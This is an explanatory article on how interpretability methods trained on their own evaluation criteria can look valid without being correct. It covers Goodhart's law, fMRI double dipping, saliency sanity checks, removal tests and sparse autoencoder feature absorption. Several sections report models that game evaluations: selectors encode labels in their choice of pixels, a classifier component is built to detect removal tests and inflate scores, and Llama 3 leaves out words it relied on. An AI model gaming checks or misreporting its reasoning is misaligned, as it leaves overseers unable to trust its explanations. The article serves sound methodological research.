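# Independent checks on interpretability methods that are trained on their own evaluation criteria

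## When a method is judged by the quantity it was trained on

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. In a language model, each layer's intermediate results are lists of numbers, often thousands long, with one list for each word or word fragment of the text. Each list is called an *activation*. The network uses its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's. An interpretability method takes in activations, parameters or both and returns an explanation, such as that a pattern in the activations stands for a concept or that a few specific components do the network's arithmetic.

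Explanations of this sort are hard to check because nobody wrote the mechanism down. Developers design a training process, and the process finds the parameters. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, which can be strange. A small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, and some image classifiers have recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers have an answer to compare an explanation with only when they have built a mechanism, a feature or a hidden aim into a network themselves (*planted ground truth*).

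Elsewhere, researchers fall back on quantities they can measure. One is how closely they can rebuild the activations from an explanation. Another is how the output changes under *ablation*, which means replacing part of the network's computation with zeros, an average, or values from another input and running the network again. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model reading "the capital of France is" while the experimenter swaps in activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the swapped activations carried the difference between the two countries. The experiment gives no information about what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

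Quantities like these can test an explanation that researchers reached in some other way, but many current methods search directly for the explanation that scores best on them. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Circuit searches look for a small set of components that preserves the output when all the others are removed. Natural language autoencoders pair two language models. One turns an activation into text, the other rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards a close match between the two activations. A method's *training objective* is the quantity that its training improves. *Circular validation* means offering the method's score on that objective, or on a closely related one, as evidence that the explanation is correct.

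### The score and the correctness

Write m for an explanation, F(m) for its score and G(m) for its correctness. People define correctness in several ways. A workable version, close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding, is how well m predicts what the network will do, including on inputs and under interventions that nobody has tried yet. The method searches its set of possible explanations and returns

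m* = the m with the largest F(m).

Researchers report F(m*), but the reader wants to know G(m*). F(m*) would be an adequate substitute if F and G rose and fell together over everything the method could return. If they can diverge, the search favours both correct explanations and explanations that score better than they deserve, and F(m*) alone does not show which kind it has found. For example, the claim that a component of an image classifier detects fish could score very well on anglers' photographs even if the component responds to fingers.

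A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a method chooses among 100 candidate explanations using the score F = G + e, where G is an explanation's correctness and e is error. G and e are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Over all candidates, F and G correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71, so F is a reasonably good proxy for correctness.

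*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry, the largest is expected to be half that distance, about 2.51, above the mean. F is the sum of two independent standard normals, G and e, so its standard deviation is √2. If we pick the candidate with the highest F out of 100, its expected F is therefore 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. G and e have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average. The chosen candidate's expected correctness is thus 1.77, and treating F as a measure of correctness overstates it by a factor of two.

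Selecting by F still helped, since a candidate drawn at random would have had an expected G of 0, but selecting by G itself would have reached 2.51. A wider search raises both the winner's G and the amount by which F overstates it. The winning F is about 2.2 with 10 candidates, which overstates G by 1.1, and about 5.4 with 10,000, which overstates G by 2.7. These figures do not carry over to any real method, because training does not draw independent candidates from a list. However, a training run that adjusts millions of parameters to raise F is a very wide search.

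### New data and a new criterion

The usual precaution in machine learning is to measure the score again on *held-out data*, meaning inputs that were not used in training. How much this helps depends on what e consists of. Part of e is sampling noise, which arises because the explanation happened to suit the particular inputs used to compute the score. The rest is a mismatch between F and G that is specific to the explanation and persists on new inputs. The table gives the winner's expected values for three ways of dividing the variance of e between these two parts.

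| Make-up of e | F on the data used for selection | F on new data | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampling noise | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Half noise, half mismatch | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| All lasting mismatch | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

New data reveals the whole overstatement in the top row, but in the bottom row the score is exactly the same on new data and still twice the correctness. A researcher who saw only the two columns for F would find the bottom row the most reassuring of the three. The fish claim belongs in that row, because a new batch of anglers' photographs would also have fingers in it. Photographs of fish in open water would expose the mistake, because they show fish without fingers and the original score didn't distinguish the two.

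That calls for a *held-out criterion*, a quantity that nobody used to train the method or to choose among its results. Let H = G + h be such a quantity, where h is its error, and let c be the covariance between h and e. The winner's expected H is then 1.77 × (1 + c), which equals the true 1.77 when c = 0 and the inflated 3.55 when c = 1. Re-measuring F on new data is the special case in which c equals the mismatch share of e, which gives the 2.66 in the middle row. A test is therefore more informative the less its errors are related to the errors in the training objective. Nobody can compute c for a real network, because that would require knowing G, so researchers have to judge it from how the test works.

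*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample, from misspecification, where the objective differs from what the developer wanted. Unlimited data would remove only the estimation error. Within interpretability, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Its example is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but researchers have sometimes reported this as evidence that the network computes it.

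According to the same position paper, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. This difficulty doesn't appear in the worked example, which has a single best explanation. When there is a tie, F gives no reason to prefer one explanation, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Breaking the tie requires a different kind of test, typically a more targeted intervention on the network.

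### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem well before interpretability researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in around 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond in an interesting way, then analyse them more closely. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that using the same data for both steps, which they call double dipping, can distort the results.

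In one brain-imaging study, researchers took recordings from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the recordings to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. Then they split the recordings in two and tested whether activity in one half could identify the condition in the other. Accuracy was above 90% for both the kind of object and the task, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which showed that the original finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so that effect was real but had been inflated.

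Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since those claims may not depend on the distorted numbers and the distortion may be small.

They suggest either testing on independent data or testing a statistic that is inherently independent of the selection rule. The second option is easy to get wrong. In a simulation, they made a brain region equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under C and D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested the difference between A and B. Although the two comparisons were different, both included the noise from condition A. In 20 of 100 runs, the test found a difference between A and B that did not exist, at a threshold that should allow about 5 such errors.

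Double dipping of this kind relies mostly on noise, so independent data fixes it, but *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a version that independent data does not fix. Rubinov calls an analysis circular when researchers give a model a test it was nearly certain to pass and then treat the pass as evidence for the model. Weak comparisons can also make a test this easy. For example, one could define a score for how much the brain's wiring resembles the web of galaxies, and the brain would easily outscore a comparison model that left out what neuroscientists already know about neural wiring. The next brain scanned would presumably do the same. Rubinov estimates that circular analyses have affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

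A better comparison protects against this. In interpretability it is often a *null baseline*, a version of the method or network with the structure of interest randomised, which a sound test should give a low score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that predicted the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the number of voxels they tested. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language network, with its parameters set at random. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could tell the two apart at better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. Results that are well above chance but no higher than a randomised network's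 are harder to catch, because a researcher has to run the randomised network to notice them.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about targets is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording does not distinguish between a target that only stops being informative and one that leads to bad outcomes.

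*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes that distinction precise, using the same set-up as the worked example, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It examines how the measure and the goal correlate among the top-scoring candidates as selection gets stricter. Further optimisation is useless for the goal in the *weak* form of the law and harmful to it in the *strong* form. When the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur.

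With normally distributed errors, the effect is mild, and the correlation among top candidates fades extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal keeps rising with the measure. Their formula gives the goal's share of the measure as one half when the goal and the discrepancy have equal variance, as in the worked example. The example is therefore at the mild end of the range.

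If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, stricter selection improves the goal up to a point, after which it stays flat however high the measure goes. With a power-law tail, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the goal first improves and then falls back to its level without selection. At that stage, a top score almost always reflects a huge error, and among the top scorers, candidates with a lower goal tend to have a higher measure. If the size of the errors also depends on the goal, so that the worst candidates have the heaviest tails, the expected goal can fall without limit.

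El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the two correlate at 0.9, one can safely pick about the top half of candidates. Picking the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and picking the top 1% requires 0.99995. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Measure and goal correlated at 0.8 over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

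These results apply to interpretability only loosely. Scores such as the share of variation that a reconstruction recovers have a ceiling, whereas the theorems concern measures that can grow without limit. The errors are also unlikely to be independent of correctness, and Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence matters. In one heavy-tailed case with dependence, a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster. It is still useful to ask whether a badly wrong explanation could score extremely well on a training objective. If some trick earns a near-perfect score without a correct explanation, a strong enough search is likely to find it. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. For an interpretability method, that point is also hard to locate afterwards, because G is not observed.

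### Degrees of independence

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat independence as "a matter of degree". Agreement between very similar ways of measuring something shows reliability, while agreement between very different ways shows validity. In one set of animal experiments they re-examined, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one correlated with each other. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box, so most of what the wheel measured was specific to the wheel.

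Tests of interpretability methods fall along a similar scale. The claim about the fish detector can illustrate four points on that scale.

- *The same quantity on new data.* Researchers score the claim on more anglers' photographs. This removes sampling noise and nothing else.
- *Another quantity computed from the same signal.* They take the component's activations on the same kind of photograph and compute a different statistic, such as a rank correlation in place of an accuracy. The number is new, but the fingers inflate it as they inflated the original, much as condition A's noise leaked into the second test in the fMRI simulation.
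- *An outcome the method never saw.* They ablate the component and check whether the classifier now fails on fish in open water, as the claim implies. A component that responds to fingers would make no difference there. The people who built the method still choose the outcome, though, and may settle on one that suits it.
- *An outcome fixed in advance by people who did not build the method.* Another team trains a classifier with a known fish detector in it, or with none, writes down the answer, and hands over the network without it. Nobody can tune the method to the answer. The remaining doubt is whether a network with a planted mechanism resembles the networks people want explained.

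A test can also move down this scale when people use it to choose between methods. If a team trains twenty versions of a method and publishes the one that does best on an outside test, the outside score has become part of F and is inflated by the selection. The team then needs another test that played no part in the choice. The same thing happens more slowly when a whole field adopts a benchmark and keeps the methods that do well on it.

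## Early cases: explanations of inputs that learned to pass removal tests

Interpretability researchers encountered this problem early, in methods that explain a single prediction by marking the parts of the input that mattered to it. For an image, these methods usually produce a *saliency map*, a picture of the same size in which the important pixels stand out. For a text, they highlight words. Some of these methods use gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others, such as LIME and SHAP, repeatedly hide different parts of the input and estimate each part's contribution from how the prediction changes.

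### Convincing pictures from untrained networks

People often judged saliency maps by eye. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, that looked like evidence that the network had used the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network at all, using two kinds of altered network as null baselines. In the first test, they took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, redrawing the map for the same image at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

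Plain gradients and the maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces more attractive pictures, but they stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. The pictures from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also stayed the same. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the input, the bird's outline survived several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, lost all correlation with the original almost immediately.

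Adebayo and colleagues attribute the appeal of these pictures to their close resemblance to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained network. Edges trace the object that a viewer already believes to be important, so the viewer easily mistakes them for the network's reasons. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the input, so the input's shape shows through even when the gradient is random.

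Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images affects the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and two similar maps could both be correct. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one task, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the correct photograph. They conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

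Passing the check is even weaker evidence when a method was designed with the check in mind, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) suggests its method was. Passing shows that the map varies with the model's parameters, but meaningless noise computed from those parameters would vary with them too. The check can still rule methods out. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, and other researchers have run random-weight tests on sparse autoencoders.

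### Keeping and deleting the marked part

Removal tests replace the viewer's judgement with the network's output. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its prediction on the full input x, and let r be the part that the explanation marks. The two standard tests are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence in its prediction drops a lot when the marked part is deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning that confidence drops little when only the marked part is kept. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. If its confidence is 30% without the marked words and 85% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting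 evidence.

Removal tests can mislead because a review with its most important words missing is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may drop because the text is strange, even if it did not rely on the missing words. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining as a remedy. Researchers delete the parts of each input that a method ranks highest, train a new network on what remains, and check whether accuracy falls. The new network has been trained on inputs with gaps, but it is not the network that needed explaining, and it can learn from the positions of the gaps.

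### How a selection can carry the answer

Testing many subsets of every input is slow. Two methods, L2X and INVASE, avoid this by training a network called a *selector*, which reads the whole input and chooses which parts to keep. A second network, the *predictor*, receives only those parts and predicts the label. In the general form, training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log q(y | kept parts of x) − λ × (number of parts kept),

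where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ is the price of keeping a part. (L2X fixes the number of parts instead of charging for them.) The first term rewards selections from which the label can be predicted, so a form of sufficiency has become the training objective.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that a selector can do well on this objective by classifying the input itself and encoding the answer in its choice of features. They trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and allowed it to reveal one pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel cannot show that much about a digit, so the predictor was relying on which pixel the selector had chosen.

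A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and choose ten pixels along the top edge that are black in every image. The selector reveals the first pixel when the image shows a 0, the second when it shows a 1, and so on. The predictor receives a position S and a pixel value v, and the information they carry about the digit y is

I(y; S, v) = I(y; S) + I(y; v | S) = log₂(10) + 0 ≈ 3.3 bits.

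Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂(10) bits. The code supplies them, so the predictor can be right every time even though the pixel is always black. Without the code, its accuracy from a black pixel on the top edge would be 10%. An MNIST image has 784 positions, enough for 78 per digit, so the selector could also use the code to signal how certain the classification is.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and the objective penalizes each part kept, the best-scoring selector never keeps more than one part. Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem, because the code works equally well on them; the 96.0% was measured on images outside the training set. The same thing could happen with a text explanation that identifies an activation for a decoder without describing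 it.

The selector can also hide an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the informative test, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and reveal only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer from the choice of image whether troponin was abnormal. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin had played a part.

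### An evaluator trained on random subsets

The code works only because the selector and predictor learned it together. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with each part randomly deleted with probability one half. Because the deletions are random, their positions carry no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn to predict it from the remaining values. It receives the explainer's selections only after this training. The table gives the results on MNIST.

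| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. In REAL-X, the method Jethani and colleagues propose, the predictor learns from random subsets, as the evaluator does, and never adapts to the selector. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

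The low scores are good evidence against the first three methods. The high score is weaker evidence for REAL-X, because the evaluator is trained the same way as REAL-X's own predictor, so its score closely resembles REAL-X's training objective. Two other tests were more independent. On synthetic data with a planted input that determined which other inputs mattered, REAL-X always selected that input, while the other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. However, the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, which doesn't show whether a model had relied on them.

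Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, later found a gap in the evaluator. They say an explanation *encodes* the label if the choice of inputs carries information about the label beyond what the inputs' values show. One of their examples amounts to three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a with probability 0.9, and if c is tails, it matches b with probability 0.9. An explainer limited to showing one coin can show a when c is heads and b when c is tails, so c determines the choice but is never shown.

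An evaluator that sees only coin a assigns a 70% chance to the label matching a (the average of 90% and 50%). But the label matches the coin this explainer selects 90% of the time, so the average log score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or −0.44. An explainer that always shows a, and so cannot encode anything, scores −0.61. The evaluator therefore ranks the misleading explanation higher. Showing c together with the relevant coin would score −0.33, better than either, but the explainer can show only one coin.

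Puli and colleagues prove that the evaluator's best possible score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. This guarantee no longer holds when the explanation has to be short, as explanations for people usually do. REAL-X, which is trained on essentially the evaluator's criterion, learned to encode when they limited it to selecting a single feature. In a simulation, its selections matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of the inputs. On a cat-and-dog image task, where it could show one of four patches, its selections matched the pattern on every image.

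Their replacement score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information carried by the choice of inputs. They used it to examine how the language model Llama 3 explained its judgements of short film reviews. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the two adjectives, so that the adjective first used for the reviewer's day described the film instead. The prompt asked the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, the model gave the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The penalty is difficult to apply because researchers have to estimate it with further trained models and choose how heavily to weight it.

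### Searching for the best removal score

A selector and predictor trained together can develop a shared code. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ruled this out by keeping the model fixed and searching for the word ranking with the best removal scores for each sentence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already used the two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as search objectives. Zhou and Shah go further and argue that this should be normal practice. If these tests measure the quality of an explanation, they ask why anyone would use a method such as LIME, which was designed around a different idea and only scored on them afterwards.

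They tried this on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each ranking, they removed words one by one, starting with the most important, then added them back to an empty sentence in the same order, and averaged each removal score over all the steps. The average sentence has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, so they used *beam search*, which builds the ranking word by word and keeps only the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The search took slightly less time than LIME.

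| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah anticipate the objection from Goodhart's law and say their findings "largely dispel" it. They scored the rankings on four other metrics, where beam search beat LIME on two and lost on two. When they added noise to the rankings, the beam search scores fell only slightly faster than the others. These checks show that the search hadn't produced something absurd, but they all use the same model's output on sentences with words missing, so they share many of the target metrics' errors.

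Zhou and Shah's test with planted ground truth is more independent. As they acknowledge, it differs in kind from the removal metrics, because an explainer has no access to the planted answer and so cannot optimise for it. They gave sentences random labels, inserted or replaced words so that only those words revealed the label, and trained a model on the result. An explainer should rank the planted words at the top. Across six versions of the test, beam search did better than LIME in one, worse in two and equally well in three. The average share of planted words ranked at the top was 0.79 for both methods. Beam search had beaten LIME on the removal metrics, but it had no overall advantage here. Zhou and Shah point out that its one win came where the planted change closely resembled the deletions that those metrics use.

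Their argument therefore justifies producing explanations by search, since the resulting explanations were about as good as LIME's and took no longer to compute. But it does not show that the explanations' better removal score is evidence that they are better than LIME's. The search was also fairly safe, because it could only reorder about 19 words and the model could not adapt to it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how changing a model can inflate its explanations' scores on removal tests. They gave a film-review classifier an extra component that detects whether the input is a whole review, only the marked words, or a review with the marked words deleted. The component passes whole reviews to the original classifier, and for the other two it sets the confidence to whatever scores well on the removal tests. Comprehensiveness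 for one explanation method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions on whole reviews and the highlighted words were essentially unchanged. For randomly highlighted words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues built this component on purpose, but a method that trains the model and its explanations together could reward similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

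They also obtained high scores from EVAL-X by highlighting the words most typical of whichever label the classifier had predicted, without looking at how it reached the prediction. Given 100 such words, EVAL-X was 92.4% accurate, against 92.5% for the classifier. EVAL-X measures how informative the words are about the label, and these words are informative, but it does not test whether the classifier used them.

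### What later work has kept and revised

Methods without a trained selector can also leak the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show this for LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which explain one chosen class at a time and can give low scores to evidence against it. In their example, a hospital note reads "denies chest pain" and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. With the word "denies" left out, the chance appears to be 80%. Jethani and colleagues still use the evaluator trained on random subsets as their standard. Retraining on the explainer's own deletions has worked less well, because the new network can learn to infer the answer from which features were deleted. Puli and colleagues prove that this kind of test can give its best score to an explanation that encodes the answer in this way, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the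 test also has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remain in wide use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations of its output. It chooses LIME and a version of SHAP partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tasks, so the scores to some extent reflect that selection. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two tests to generated text and encounters a new limit. A language model can often produce the same answer from memory after the relevant sentence is deleted, so the deletion may have little effect even if the model used the sentence when it was there.

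*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses *completeness*, the requirement that the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Some methods guarantee completeness by construction, and the paper notes that they trivially pass evaluations that use it as a metric.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) revises the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the kinds of altered input those interventions create. The second condition addresses the old objection that removal tests use text unlike anything in the model's training data. It also brings the test closer to the training objective, because researchers grade the model's explanations using the same kinds of deletion it was trained on. Predicting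 the effects of interventions outside that set would be a more independent test, but the definition does not require it.

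## Sparse autoencoders: what reconstruction and sparsity reward

Highlighting parts of an input doesn't show what a network does between its input and its output. To study that, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network's activations. Each number in an activation tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. On this account, an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE is meant to recover that list. Researchers call these directions the network's *features*.

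### From an activation to a sparse code and back

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, the sparse code, and its decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

Each position in z is a *latent*. Its row of the matrix E and its entry in b determine which activations switch it on, and its column of the matrix D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, where x had 2,304 numbers and z had 73,728, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

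Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The sum in brackets is the *L1 penalty*, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Developers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by halving its activations and doubling the lengths of its decoder directions.

The penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. If a feature is present with strength a and a latent has exactly the right direction, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives the latent an activation of z = a − λ/2. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a small synthetic network by re-fitting the strengths of the active latents. The strengths rose by 22.5% in an L1 SAE and barely changed in a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

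Several newer designs also avoid the L1 penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train each of several nested subsets of latents to approximate the activation on its own. None of these objectives depends on what the network later does with x.

### Scores and their distance from the loss

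Developers usually report how accurate the reconstruction is and how many latents it uses. The standard measure of accuracy is explained variance,

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. *L0* is the average number of active latents per input. A third score, *loss recovered*, comes from running the language model with x̂ in place of x and measuring how well it still predicts the next token (a word or word fragment):

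loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − loss with x).

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 when the activation is replaced with zeros, and 3.35 when it is replaced with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then 95%, although the model's loss has gone up by 12%. Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that most reconstructions look good by comparison.

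Explained variance is the reconstruction term of the training objective on another scale, since its denominator does not depend on the SAE. The sparsity penalty, or k, controls L0. Loss recovered is further from the objective, because an ordinary SAE never receives the model's output during training. However, an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly will recover all of the loss whatever directions it uses, so a high score adds little information once the reconstruction is good. It adds even less for end-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024. These SAEs are trained to minimise the divergence between the model's output with x and its output with x̂, so loss recovered is closely related to their training objective.

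### When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong latents. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and c never occurs without p. The activation for "short" is x = p + c. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs x with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a merged latent in the direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs x with a single activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the merged latent gives a lower training loss on x.

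The second SAE still needs a latent for p to handle other words that start with S, so the two dictionaries are the same size. Suppose p occurs in 25% of inputs and c in 5%. The averages per input are then as follows.

| | Latents for p and c | Latents for p and the merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| How often the p latent is active when p is present | 100% | 80% |

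Both dictionaries have perfect explained variance and loss recovered, and would on new text too, but the wrong one has the lower training loss. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that at equal reconstruction quality the L1 penalty favours merging two such features, whatever their strengths. A TopK limit also favours merging, because fully merging the features frees one of the k active latents, which the SAE can use to reduce its error elsewhere.

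In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem *feature absorption*. They trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic activations with four features, using the frequencies in the table. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with the most common one, the SAE learned the merged direction, and the latent for the common feature stayed off whenever both were present.

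Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. One latent in a published SAE seems to stand for "starts with S" and is active on most such words, but on "short" it is inactive and a latent specific to that word is active instead. They prompted the model to name the first letter and ablated latents one at a time. On "short", ablating the word-specific latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter through that latent.

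This test is fairly independent because the SAE's training objective includes neither spelling nor the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. They point out that absorption matters most when a latent must catch every case of a behaviour, such as deception. A latent with gaps can look right in every example where it is active, and the gaps are easy to miss because nobody is shown the inputs where it stayed off.

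Jin and colleagues propose an additional penalty, calculated across a batch of inputs, for spreading one concept over several similar latents. They derived the penalty from a formal model of absorption, so a low absorption score is weaker evidence for an SAE trained with it than for one trained without it.

### Looking for planted features

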